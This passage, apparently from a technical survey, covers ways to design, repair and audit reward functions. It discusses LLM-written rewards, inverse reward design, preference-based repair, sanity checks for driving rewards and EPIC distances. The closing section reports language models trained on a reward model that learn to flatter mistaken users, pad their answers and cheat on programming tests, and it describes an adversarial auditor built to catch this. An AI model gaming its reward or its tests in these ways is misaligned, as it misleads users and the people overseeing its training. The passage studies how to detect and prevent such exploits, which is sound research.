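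Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward, and all methods within a collection used the same learning algorithm. Most searches trained 40 policies, in five rounds of eight rewards each, and the researchers repeated each search five or ten times. CARD trained about a tenth as many policies and did worse, though by less than the researchers expected. CARD can check before training whether a new reward ranks earlier successes above failures.

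REvolve did best in three of the four collections, and RDA did best on the humanoid tasks. None of the other methods consistently beat the rest. But in this comparison, REvolve ranked its rewards by the simulator's success measure or reference reward instead of by human preferences. The result supports REvolve's way of keeping and combining rewards, but it doesn't show whether asking people helps.

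The researchers then tested 30 design choices by adding each to Eureka, RDA and CARD wherever it applied. They ran these tests on nine tasks with five repetitions each. Only four choices clearly helped:

- giving the language model the last four turns of its history
- summarising the feedback it receives
- ranking rewards by success at the task
- judging each policy at the point in training where it earned the most reward, instead of at the end

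With 30 choices and 95% confidence intervals, one or two effects would be expected to appear by chance even if none of the choices mattered. Four clear benefits are more than that, but one could still be due to chance. Judging a policy at its peak also doesn't protect against exploits, because a policy that finds an exploit may earn its highest return by using it.

A few simple choices did work well together. The researchers tried 24 variants of RDA on four robot-arm tasks and arrived at a version called ERA-U. Among other changes, it evaluates policies at their peak, has the language model explain a reward's design before writing the code, and keeps the previous winner unless a new reward beats it. ERA-U outperformed every method in the original comparison except REvolve, although it doesn't use the benchmark's score during a search. A second version, ERA-S, ranks rewards by the reference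 reward instead of a vision-language model's judgement, and outperformed REvolve too. Both stayed ahead when the researchers excluded the tasks used during development.

Later rounds improved the policies less than earlier ones. The researchers think this is because most of the rewards were weighted sums and the language model mainly adjusted the weights. Adjusting weights can't correct a term that measures the wrong thing. The rewards also did not generally move closer to the reference reward over the rounds.

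Feedback mattered most on hard tasks. In a separate test, Eureka wrote 16 rewards either all at once or over several rounds. This made little difference on most of the ten robot-arm tasks, since a second round can add little when the first already solves the task. But on three of the harder ones (opening a drawer, inserting a peg and moving an object), writing all 16 at once gave the worst results.

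### Behaviour behind the high scores

Two of the BIRD paper's authors also watched 257 recordings of trained policies without knowing which method had produced each one. They rated how fully each policy completed its task and how natural its behaviour looked, meaning how closely it matched the way they expected the task to be done.

On the humanoid tasks, a robot had to walk or to crawl through a tunnel. Nine of the 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, but the robots flailed frantically and the raters judged all nine policies unnatural. To check whether the learning algorithm was the cause, the researchers wrote two policies by hand. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned about as much reference reward as the learned policies.

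Because no learning algorithm produced the scripted policies, they show that strange behaviour can score well under the reference reward itself. They don't show that hopping scores higher than an ordinary walk, which it would have to do to be an exploit. If the two score the same, the reward doesn't favour walking, and training may settle on whatever is easiest to learn. Eureka, REvolve and other methods ranked candidates by the reference reward, which could not reliably distinguish walking from flailing on these tasks.

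In another task, a robot had to scratch an itch on a simulated patient's arm. One policy scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kg and enough to cause severe pain. The reference reward includes terms for contact force, so either those terms did not penalise this or other terms outweighed them. The policy scored poorly on the simulator's separate reward, which represents the patient's preferences.

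The study had only two raters, both authors who knew its purpose. They agreed fairly well about completion (correlation 0.83) but less well about naturalness (0.54). The humanoid tasks left little room for doubt, because 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible. The force on the patient's arm was measured directly and doesn't depend on the raters.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

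Eureka and its successors replace a reward that produces bad behaviour. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) keeps the written reward but changes how the robot uses it. Designers usually write a reward with particular situations in mind, so the robot should treat it as evidence of what its designer wanted in those situations and remain uncertain about what the designer would want in others.

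In their main example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward on maps that contain only dirt, grass and the target. When the robot later comes across lava, it may drive straight through if it follows the reward literally, because she never thought to penalise lava.

Suppose that a reward is a weighted sum of features of a route, such as the number of steps on grass. Let $w^*$ be the weights that express what the designer really wants and $\tilde{w}$ the weights she wrote down. Let $\tilde{\phi}$ be the average features of the routes a robot would take on the training maps if it followed $\tilde{w}$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that she is more likely to write a reward if the resulting routes are good by her true standard:

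$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde{\phi}\right)$$

The number $\beta$ represents how skilled she is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward:

$$P(w^* \mid \tilde{w}) \propto \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde{\phi}\right)}{Z(w^*)}\,P(w^*)$$

$P(w^*)$ is the probability the robot gave that reward beforehand, and $Z(w^*)$ is the sum of the exponential over every reward the designer could have written. No route on the training maps crosses lava, so every route has zero lava steps. The weight on lava therefore drops out of both the exponential and $Z$, and the robot can't infer from the written reward whether lava is good or bad.

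Computing $Z$ exactly would mean planning a route for every possible reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it either by sampling some of those rewards or by treating the written reward as if the designer had demonstrated the resulting route $\beta$ times.

The robot then draws a sample of possible true rewards and chooses the route with the highest worst-case reward across the sample. If the sampled values of a lava square range from −10 to +10, the robot plans as if lava were worth −10 and goes around it if the detour loses less reward than that. In practice, taking the worst value separately at each step worked better than taking the worst reward for the whole route, because one sampled reward might not capture the danger of every kind of terrain.

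In tests on maps with 5% lava, the inference greatly reduced how often the robot drove onto it, even when the robot saw only 50 numbers describing each square and had no label for lava. Both the literal robot and the one using the inference did worse when the written reward used a program's terrain labels. The program sometimes labelled lava as the target, which attracted the literal robot. The inference became harder because the labels are not a weighted sum of the 50 numbers, so it had to find weights that reproduced the behaviour as well as estimate their uncertainty. The researchers generated the written rewards themselves, without human designers.

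They also modelled a reward that depends on a misleading measurement. Two sensors gave matching terrain readings during training, and the written reward relied on one of them. On the test maps, one sensor classified some lava squares as the target, while the other classified them as grass. A robot that literally followed the written reward went to these squares, while one that used the inference went to a target on which both sensors' readings matched.

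Inverse reward design could help with one of the problems in Booth and colleagues' study, where people wrote rewards that worked in the layouts they had watched but failed in others. It can't help when the reward already fails where the designer tested it. If the makers of the boat race had accepted the game's score as their reward, the method would infer from the boat's circling that they wanted it to circle. The method therefore makes most sense after a designer has revised the reward until the policy behaves well in testing.

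A robot that assumes the worst about anything new will avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected inferring the intended reward to be most useful for deciding what to ask the designer. In their experiments, they used small maps and rewards that were weighted sums, and they assumed that designers make random mistakes. But most participants in Booth and colleagues' study made the same mistake of judging states one at a time.

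### Repairing a reward with comparisons

Preference-Based Reward Repair, the method of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, asks people to compare behaviour but doesn't learn a whole reward from their answers. It starts from the designer's reward and learns a correction to it:

$$\hat{r}(s,a,s') = r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

Here $r_{\text{proxy}}$ is the designer's reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ through action $a$, and $g$ is a neural network that starts at zero. The method also needs a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations. Each round has four steps.

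1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Record several episodes of this policy and the same number of the reference policy.
3. Ask a person to compare the recordings in pairs, with one from each policy in every pair.
4. Fit $g$ to all the comparisons collected so far.

To fit the correction, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that people usually prefer the episode with the higher return and make more mistakes when the returns are close:

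$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat{r}(\tau_1) - \hat{r}(\tau_2))}}$$

$\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are two recorded episodes, and $\hat{r}(\tau)$ is an episode's discounted return under the corrected reward. The usual way to learn from comparisons is to choose the reward that makes the observed answers most probable. The repair method adds two penalties:

$$\mathcal{L}(g) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \frac{\lambda_1}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+}\left[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\right] + \frac{\lambda_2}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-} g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2$$

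The loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ is small when the corrected reward predicts the person's answers. $D^+$ contains the pairs that the designer's original reward already ranked as the person did, and the first penalty discourages any correction to them. $D^-$ contains the pairs that the original reward ranked wrongly, and the second penalty discourages a correction to the preferred episode in each, so the method mostly lowers the reward of the other episode. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ shrink as the number of pairs in $D^+$ grows.

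Suppose a robot can take one of three routes, and the designer's reward gives 10 for route A, 8 for B and 5 for C. B is actually the best route, C is second and A is worst. The robot's policy takes A, the reference policy takes C, and a person comparing the two prefers C. Lowering A's reward below 5 fits this preference and leaves B with the highest reward, so the robot finds the best route after a single comparison that did not include it. Raising C's reward above 10 would also fit the preference, but the robot would then just copy the reference policy.

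This works because the designer's reward was too high for the bad route, as it is in most exploits. The method can fail if the reward is too low for the best route. Suppose there is also a route D that is better than all the others but gets a reward of only 2. After the first round, the robot takes B. The person prefers B to C, and the reward already ranks them that way, so the method makes no correction and the robot never tries D. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe a similar case as a weakness of their method.

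### Testing the repair method

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method in four environments. Three came from Pan and colleagues, and the fourth was a small grid on which a robot waters tomatoes.

| Task | Fault in the designer's reward | Reference policy | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set COVID-19 restrictions | Ignores the political cost of lockdowns, so restrictions stay strict when few people are infected | Imitates real governments | 6,241 |
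| Give insulin to a patient | Puts the cost of treatment before the patient's health | Imitates a few runs of a simple controller | 1,521 |
| Merge onto a motorway | Counts average speed, so cars block the ramp | Imitates a few runs of a model of human driving | 361 |
| Water tomatoes | A sprinkler square makes all the tomatoes look watered, so the robot stays there | Waters only some of the tomatoes | 361 |

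They compared the repair method with five others. One trained a policy on the designer's reward with Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty for departing from the reference policy. Two learned a new reward entirely from comparisons, one with the same kind of penalty. The fourth was residual reward modelling, which Cao and colleagues proposed in 2025. Like the repair method, it adds a learned correction to the designer's reward, but it fits the correction in the usual way and selects for comparison the pairs of the current policy's episodes it is least certain about. The fifth combined residual reward modelling with the penalty. The researchers used the true reward to choose the form and strength of the penalties, an advantage they didn't give their own method.

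After two rounds, the repair method had the best results in every environment except traffic, where learning a reward from scratch did equally well. By the end, it matched or beat every alternative in all four environments, and its policies outperformed the reference policies. Its results also varied less from one round to the next. A designer who can't measure the true reward needs this stability, because otherwise they can't know which round produced a good policy.

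The alternatives failed on the tomato task, where the true reward counted only the first visit to each tomato. Under residual reward modelling, the robot headed for the sprinkler and passed a few tomato squares on the way. The comparisons favoured episodes in which it passed more of them, so the method raised the reward for those squares and the robot never explored the rest of the grid. The method that learned from scratch rewarded the robot for being on a tomato square even if it had already visited that tomato, so the robot stayed on one.

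Both the new loss and the comparisons with a reference policy contributed to the result. Removing the two penalties from the loss made performance less stable and lowered it in all four environments. In the tomato task, the method without the penalties raised the reward for whatever the reference policy did, and the robot copied that policy. Removing only one of the penalties hurt performance in the pandemic and insulin tasks but not in the other two. Residual reward modelling with the new loss still needed more comparisons than the repair method in every environment except traffic.

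A reference policy with random settings worked almost as well as a good one, probably because it still gave the method an example of behaviour other than the exploit. The designer's reward mattered more. When the researchers replaced it with a random one in the tomato task, the method no longer found a near-optimal policy. The method still worked when the reward was too low for some good behaviour, but it needed more comparisons in the tomato task.

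The main results come from only three runs of each method. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added six more, although these covered fewer rounds outside the tomato task. With all nine runs, the repair method was significantly better than every alternative that learned from comparisons in at least one round, except in the traffic task. It was never significantly worse once the comparisons had begun. They dropped the two best and two worst runs before averaging, so occasional failures would hardly show in these figures.

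A program, not a person, compared the episodes, choosing between them according to their true returns with some random errors. This makes the experiments feasible, since a person who spent a minute on each comparison would need about 104 hours for one round of the pandemic task, though ranking that round's 158 recordings instead might take less time. Results in the tomato task got worse when the program made more errors, so that a pair it had judged correctly 90% of the time was judged correctly only 75% of the time.

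McKinney and colleagues had found that learned rewards can fail when used to train a new policy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tested whether repaired rewards had this problem. In the traffic, insulin and pandemic tasks, new policies performed close to the best possible. Longer training on the repaired rewards improved the pandemic policy further but eventually made the insulin policy worse, so the researchers recommend training the final policy for no longer than the policies used during the repair.

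They also proved that if the policy doesn't change from one round to the next, it is at least as good as the reference policy. By then, the person has compared the two policies' episodes, and the repaired reward is consistent with all the person's answers. The policy is the best one under that reward, so its episodes rank at least as high under it as the reference policy's. The person must therefore have ranked them at least as high too.

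The proof assumes that training finds the best policy, that the person compares every possible pair of episodes without making a mistake, and that the correction fits every answer. It also assumes that people judge an episode by how far its decisions fell short of the best ones, whereas the simulated answers depended on total reward. Even then, the policy is only guaranteed to match the reference policy, which is a weak guarantee if the reference policy acts at random. A separate theorem limits the reward the method loses while learning, but it applies to a version with extra exploration that the main experiments did not use.

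### What people supply and which errors remain

All of these methods still require someone to specify what good behaviour is. They differ in how it is specified, and therefore in which mistakes can end up in the finished policy.

| Method | What people supply | Errors it can pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | A task description and a program that measures success | Loopholes in the measure of success |
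| REvolve | Comparisons of videos in every round | Faults that viewers can't see |
| RDA | An instruction | Misjudgements by the vision-language model |
| Gran Turismo method | A description of the game's states and actions, and comments on each round's winner | Misjudgements by the models that the person doesn't notice |
| Inverse reward design | A reward, the environments it was written for and a range of possible true rewards | Faults that already occur in those environments, and too much caution elsewhere |
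| Preference-Based Reward Repair | A reward, a reference policy and hundreds or thousands of comparisons per round | Good behaviour that the reward underpays and neither policy tries, and consistent mistakes in the comparisons |

Several of the methods depend on a person or model watching recordings. The ratings in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* suggest that this is more likely to work when the recordings show what determines success. Raters' judgements of completion correlated at 0.78 with the benchmark's score on the robot-arm tasks, but at only 0.36 on the assistive tasks, because viewers often couldn't see whether the tool was touching the patient or how hard it was pressing.

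The vision-language model rated poor policies about as accurately as the human raters did. On a scale from 0 to 1, its ratings of good policies differed from the benchmark's score by about 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters. A method like RDA therefore gets less reliable guidance as its policies improve.

Hidden faults would also affect comparisons between recordings. The simulated answers used to test Preference-Based Reward Repair contained random errors, which tend to average out over many comparisons. But a person who watched the robot scratch the patient's arm might consistently prefer the policy that pressed with 3 kilonewtons, and more comparisons would only make the method more confident in the wrong correction. The BIRD paper recommends giving a model that judges recordings the measurements it needs, such as the robot's speed for a task about speed. For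 the scratching task, both human and automated judges would need to see the contact force.

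## Auditing a reward for exploitable behaviour

A reward audit is a search for behaviour that receives more reward than it should. A designer can do part of it on paper before training, but other parts require many training runs. The paper checks are worth doing first because they can find faults without any training.

### Eight checks on paper

Knox and colleagues proposed eight sanity checks for a reward function.

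1. **Unsafe shaping.** Look for terms that reward a way of driving instead of an outcome, and find out whether a recognised method makes them safe.
2. **Preference ordering.** Take two episodes that almost everyone would rank the same way, and check that the better one has the higher return.
3. **Indifference points.** Calculate how much risk the reward tolerates, and compare it with the risk that people accept.
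4. **Learnable loopholes.** If trained policies share a bad habit, check whether the reward pays for it.
5. **Missing attributes.** List the outcomes that matter, such as the passengers' comfort, and look for any that the reward omits.
6. **Redundant attributes.** Look for terms that count the same outcome twice, as a collision penalty and a penalty for repair costs would.
7. **Trial and error.** Find out whether somebody tuned the reward to make a particular learner perform better.
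8. **Incomplete description.** Make sure the written specification covers the reward, discount factor, ending conditions and step duration.

A reward that fails any of checks 1 to 4 has a fault, while failing any of checks 5 to 8 is only a warning. Most of the published driving rewards that Knox and colleagues examined failed checks 1 to 3.

Check 4 needs a trained policy, and the fault it reveals can be subtle. In one racing game, the reward was higher when cars stayed near the middle of the track. They learned to stay there, so they never took the fastest line through a bend.

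### Comparing a crash with a parked car

For the preference-ordering check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway along its route. They assumed people would prefer the parked car.

Toromanoff and colleagues' reward, for example, gives 1 per step at the desired speed and subtracts 1 when the episode ends in failure. Knox and colleagues assumed a route of 1 km, a desired speed of 30 km/h and ten steps per second. The first half of the route then takes 60 seconds, or 600 steps, so a car that crashes halfway earns 600 − 1 = 599. A parked car is 30 km/h too slow, so it earns only 0.25 per step, or 25 if its episode ends after 10 seconds.

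The crash therefore earns far more than parking. The crash penalty is 1, and it would have to exceed 575 for parking to earn more. The assumption about when the parked car's episode ends matters little, since the car would have to sit still for four minutes to earn as much as the one that crashes.

Of the ten rewards that Knox and colleagues studied most closely, nine allowed a comparison between crashing and staying parked, and seven of those ranked the crash higher. CaRL's more recent reward also ranks it higher: without discounting, it gives 49 for crashing halfway and 0 for parking. Designers should know when a reward gets this ordering wrong, even if they accept it for a good reason, as Jaeger and colleagues did with CaRL to help early policies learn.

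Comparing other pairs reveals other faults. One such pair is waiting behind an obstacle that blocks the road and hitting it. One of the nine rewards, written for driving through a roundabout, subtracts 1 for each second of waiting and 10 for a collision, which ends the episode. If the road stays blocked for more than ten seconds, hitting the obstacle brings a smaller penalty than waiting.

Knox and colleagues also compared two taxi services. One always drops passengers off halfway, and the other completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. A reward for the percentage of the route completed gives both services an average of 50, although most passengers would prefer the second. CaRL's reward has the same fault if we ignore discounting and penalties.

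### How much safe driving offsets one crash

A reward that ranks parking above crashing may still tolerate frequent crashes. To find out how many, Knox and colleagues calculated the success rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return. If a trip succeeds with probability $p$ and otherwise ends in a crash, that happens when

$$G_{\text{park}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

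Knox and colleagues applied this to a reward by Isele and colleagues for crossing an intersection. The reward subtracts 0.01 for each 0.2-second step, subtracts 10 for a collision and adds 1 for reaching the other side. They assumed that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds and covers about 20 metres. An episode lasts at most 20 seconds.

| Outcome | Calculation | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes halfway | 10 steps at −0.01, then −10 | −10.1 |
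| Never moves | 100 steps at −0.01 | −1 |
| Crosses safely | 20 steps at −0.01, then +1 | 0.8 |

Solving for $p$ gives 9.1/10.9, or about 0.83. About five safe crossings therefore make up for one crash. Counting the half-crossing that ends in the crash, the car covers about 5.6 crossings, or 0.11 km, per collision. Any car that travels farther than this per collision gets more reward by driving than by staying put.

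The most cautious of the nine rewards had an indifference point of 1.02 km per collision. According to Knox and colleagues, it would favour driving even if the car crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine rewards was for a racing game, where crashes hurt nobody. The estimate for drunk drivers is rough, but the factor of 2,000 is so large that the conclusion would hold even if the estimate were far off.

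By the same equation, Isele and colleagues' reward would need a collision penalty of about 180,000 instead of 10 to require 2,000 km per collision. The time limit also matters. Some of their scenarios allow 60 seconds, which lowers the return for never moving to −3. Fewer than two safe crossings then offset a crash, even though the rewards for crossing and crashing are unchanged.

A penalty of 180,000 could easily teach a policy early in training never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves. The designer should then audit the reward with its final weights, since those determine which behaviour is best once the penalty stops changing.

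Abouelazm and colleagues argue that such checks are difficult because nobody can verify by hand that a reward does not encourage some unwanted behaviour in a domain as complex as driving. They call for automatic validation and suggest starting with programs that generate dangerous traffic scenarios.

The objection is strongest against check 4, which has no natural stopping point. Checks 2 and 3 needed only arithmetic, but they cover only the outcomes that someone thought to compare. A program that generates scenarios could widen that range, but it tests the trained policy, so the designer would still have to find out whether the reward or the training caused each failure.

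### Measuring the distance between two rewards

A designer who revises a reward may want to know how much the revision changed. Watching policies trained on the two versions can be misleading. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers state A, then B, then C, and a reward that ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's last choice.

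They proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which compares two rewards without training a policy. It first removes any potential-based shaping from each reward:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\mu(s') - \mu(s) - \gamma\,\bar{\mu}$$

Here $\mu(s)$ is the average reward for moving from state $s$ to a random state by a random action, and $\bar{\mu}$ is the average of $\mu(s)$ over random starting states. The auditor chooses the distributions of these states and actions. If shaping has added $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward, the last three terms together change by exactly the opposite amount, so the shaping disappears. The auditor then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two resulting rewards over a chosen range of transitions, known as the coverage distribution:

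$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance between two rewards is 0 if they differ only in shaping, scale or a constant, and 1 if they are exact opposites. A designer can use it to catch a revision that doesn't change which policy is best. For example, doubling every weight gives a distance of 0, so any exploit that was the best policy before the revision still is.

EPIC assumes a task that never ends, where adding a constant to every step's reward leaves the best policy unchanged. In a task that ends, the same constant acts as a survival bonus and can change the best policy. To detect this effect, the auditor has to represent the end of an episode as a state in which the agent stays forever and earns nothing.

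A small distance between the proxy and the true reward doesn't rule out an exploit, because one transition with too high a reward barely affects the correlation but a policy can repeat it indefinitely. Suppose an environment has 10 states and 10 actions, and therefore 1,000 conceivable transitions, which the auditor weights equally. In every state, the true reward is 1 for half of the transitions and −1 for the rest. The proxy is identical except that it gives 2 instead of −1 for one transition that leaves the agent in the same state.

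The EPIC distance between these rewards is only about 0.05. Yet an agent that repeats the transition forever receives 2 per step under the proxy, twice as much as the best intended behaviour, and gets the lowest possible true return.

Gleave and colleagues proved a limit on how much can go wrong. Let $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ be the best policies under rewards $R_A$ and $R_B$. Then

$$J_A(\pi_A) - J_A(\pi_B) \le \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A, R_B)$$

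The norm $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ measures the size of the rewards. For every transition, $K$ times its share of the coverage distribution must be at least the probability that either policy makes that transition at any given time. In the example, the exploit makes one transition with certainty and that transition has a share of 1 in 1,000, so $K$ is 1,000. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a norm of 1, the limit is about 76,000. Any two policies in this environment differ by at most 200, so the limit gives the designer no protection.

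Later work found further weaknesses in EPIC. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC evaluates learned rewards on transitions unlike those in their training data, where the rewards are unreliable. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses comparisons where only some transitions are available. *STARC* (2023) proves that no distance of EPIC's type is sound. A sound distance would limit the loss as a share of the range of possible returns, with one constant for every pair of rewards.

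All of these distances also require a second reward to compare against. The distance between versions 4 and 5 of a driving reward measures how much they differ but doesn't show which is better. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by several methods and placing more trust in a large group of rewards that agree. This could also work for rewards that several designers wrote independently, unless they all made the same mistake.

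### Scoring saved episodes again

A designer who has saved recordings of earlier exploits can score them under each new version of the reward before training on it. This takes seconds, and it shows whether a revision has brought back an old exploit.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) automated this in CARD, one of the methods in the BIRD comparison, which they describe in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*. CARD trains a policy on the language model's first reward and saves successful and failed attempts. When the language model revises the reward, CARD rescores the saved attempts with the new reward. If too few of the successes outscore the failures, CARD skips training and sends the result back to the language model with two of the saved attempts.

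In an invented example, a car drives a 100-metre route, and an episode ends when the car arrives, crashes or has used 1,000 steps.

- Version A gives 1 for every metre driven forwards. The trained car circles a roundabout.
- Version B gives 1 only for each new metre of the route, and 0.2 for every step the car survives.
- Version C reduces the survival bonus to 0.05.
- Version D also subtracts 20 for a crash.

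| Saved episode | Steps | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives to the destination | 200 | 100 | 140 | 110 | 110 |
| Circles the roundabout | 1,000 | 400 | 210 | 60 | 60 |
| Stays parked | 1,000 | 0 | 200 | 50 | 50 |
| Crashes halfway | 100 | 50 | 70 | 55 | 35 |

The designer wrote version B to stop the circling, but the saved circling episode still earns more than the intended drive, 210 against 140. The designer can find this out without training on version B. Version C fixes that fault but ranks a crash above a parked car. Version D ranks all four episodes acceptably.

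CARD itself would not have detected the circling. It compares average reward per step, because successful attempts tend to end sooner and failed ones can accumulate more reward by lasting longer. Under version A, the intended drive averages 0.5 per step and circling 0.4, so CARD would rank the drive higher. But the learning algorithm maximises the return, which is 400 for circling and 100 for the drive. A designer looking for exploits should therefore compare returns, using the same discount factor as in training.

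CARD also tolerates some wrong rankings, which is reasonable when the aim is to avoid wasted training. But in an audit, one exploit that scores higher than the intended behaviour is enough to reject a reward.

Sun and colleagues tested CARD on 12 robot-arm tasks. On 10 of them, its policies roughly matched or outperformed policies trained on rewards written by human experts. Removing the feedback from re-scored attempts reduced performance on all three tasks where the researchers tried it. But on two of nine tasks, a third round of revision made the policy considerably worse, so the check doesn't ensure that a new version is better.

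Re-scoring saved episodes can't reveal an exploit that none of them contains. Under version D, a car that drives 99 metres and waits there until time runs out earns 99 + 50 = 149, more than the 110 for arriving. No saved episode shows this behaviour, so the table doesn't reveal the loophole.

The recordings also have to store more than total rewards, because a new term may depend on speeds or distances. If a revision changes when episodes end, the designer has to cut the old recordings at the new end point before scoring them.

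### Searching for revealing environments

He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, automated the search for situations in which a reward fails. They extended inverse reward design, which treats a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. Their method chooses the situations for which the designer will write the next reward.

1. The designer writes a reward that produces good behaviour in a few environments.
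2. The program infers which true rewards could have led the designer to write it, and represents them by a sample.
3. It examines a random selection of other environments and picks the one where the designer's next answer should reduce its uncertainty the most.
4. The designer watches the robot in that environment and revises the reward.

In step 3, the program scores an environment $M$ by its expected information gain:

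$$f(M) = H(w^* \mid \text{data}) - \mathbb{E}\left[H(w^* \mid \text{data and the answer for } M)\right]$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and $w^*$ stands for the weights of the true reward. An environment scores highly if the best behaviour there depends on which of the possible rewards is the true one. If the same route is best under all of them, the designer's answer would give the program no new information.

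He and Dragan tested the method on a simulated car that had to merge into the leftmost lane among other cars and traffic cones. Its reward was a weighted sum of six features, such as speed and distance from other cars. With simulated designers, the method led to better rewards than picking environments at random or those where cars and cones were closest. One of the most revealing environments was a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the robot car crashed. The crowded environments were often repetitive, and the car could already handle them with earlier versions of the reward.

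He and Dragan then asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design rewards over four rounds. The cars planned each drive directly from the reward, without training, so every revision took effect immediately. They counted violations of seven criteria, including collisions, leaving the road and stopping. Rewards designed with the method's environments led to the fewest violations on average in new situations.

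Some of the environments that the experts rated most revealing involved no violation, but in several of these the car narrowly avoided a collision. A search that maximised the number of violations would have missed these cases, which most designers would want to know about.

The method's main limitation is the amount of computation it needs. In every round, it must plan a drive for each sampled reward in each candidate environment, so 100 rewards and 50 environments require 5,000 plans. This was practical because the simple simulator could compute many plans together. If every sampled reward instead needed a policy that took 32 hours to train, as Roach's did, 100 rewards would take about 133 days on one processor. He and Dragan leave open how to combine the method with reinforcement learning.

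The program can also only propose environments its simulator can produce, and it assumes some weighting of the features expresses what the designer wants. If a feature is missing, the designer has to notice that from the car's behaviour and add it. The program then recalculates what all the earlier rewards imply.

### Training a model to find exploits

Another way to find exploits is to train a policy to look for them. Xiaomi used an agent to search its coding environments for leaks. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to reward models in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, training two systems against each other while leaving the reward model unchanged.

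One is a language model called the Hacker, which learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The other, the Auditor, is a small network that estimates the probability $A(x,y)$ that answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is genuinely good. It reads the reward model's internal activations, not the answer's text. The Hacker maximises

$$R(x,y) + \lambda \log A(x,y) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}$$

The first term is the reward model's score. The second penalises answers that the Auditor detects as exploits, so the Hacker has to keep finding less obvious ones. The third keeps the Hacker close to the original language model, which prevents it from producing gibberish.

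Beigi and colleagues train the Auditor on good and bad examples. The good examples are answers that people preferred and that also passed an independent check. The bad examples are answers from the Hacker that score higher than the preferred answer and whose activations differ from the rejected answer's in an unusual direction.

The researchers then trained a new policy on the reward model's score multiplied by a power of the Auditor's estimate:

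$$R_{\text{gated}}(x,y) = R(x,y)\,A(x,y)^{k}$$

A suspected exploit loses most of its reward. The exponent $k$ was 2 or 3, depending on the task.

The researchers looked at three exploits: agreeing with users who are wrong, writing needlessly long answers, and passing programming tests by cheating. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The fourth column shows what happened when they retrained the reward model with the Hacker's answers instead of using the Auditor.

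| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Reward model alone | Reward model retrained on exploits | With the Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives in to a mistaken user | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Average length (words or word parts) | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Cheats on programming tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Passes hidden programming tests | 31.6% | 37.1% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

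Retraining the reward model is the closest of these to an ordinary reward revision. It removed many exploits, but the Auditor removed more without reducing performance on the hidden tests. The pattern was the same for two other language models. Even with the Auditor, Llama cheated on the tests almost five times as often as before reinforcement learning.

The Auditor distinguished genuine answers from exploits much better than the reward model did. On 500 genuine answers and 500 high-scoring exploits, the reward model's average scores were 0.91 and 0.89 respectively, while the Auditor's were 0.89 and 0.21. GPT-4, which read only the text, averaged 0.78 and 0.34.

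An Auditor trained on one exploit was less reliable on others. Beigi and colleagues measured reliability as the probability that the Auditor ranks a random genuine answer above a random exploit, where 0.5 is chance. This probability was 0.75 to 0.77 when the Auditor was trained on flattery and tested on excessive length, or the reverse, but only 0.55 to 0.62 when either the training or the test involved cheating on programs. An Auditor may therefore miss an exploit unlike any that the Hacker found.

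The Auditor becomes part of the reward, so a policy could exploit its mistakes too. Beigi and colleagues argue that it can withstand ordinary training because it has already faced a Hacker designed to deceive it. They acknowledge that the method requires access to the reward model's activations and can't correct faults in the human preferences themselves. A hand-written driving reward has no activations to read, so only the Hacker part of the method applies to it.

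One of their measurements suggests a quicker check, which is to read the attempts with the highest rewards first. Among the highest-scoring answers in the programming task, they counted 303 exploits and only 2 genuine solutions. The counts were 109 and 10 for excessive length, and 74 and 32 for flattery.

### Checks after training

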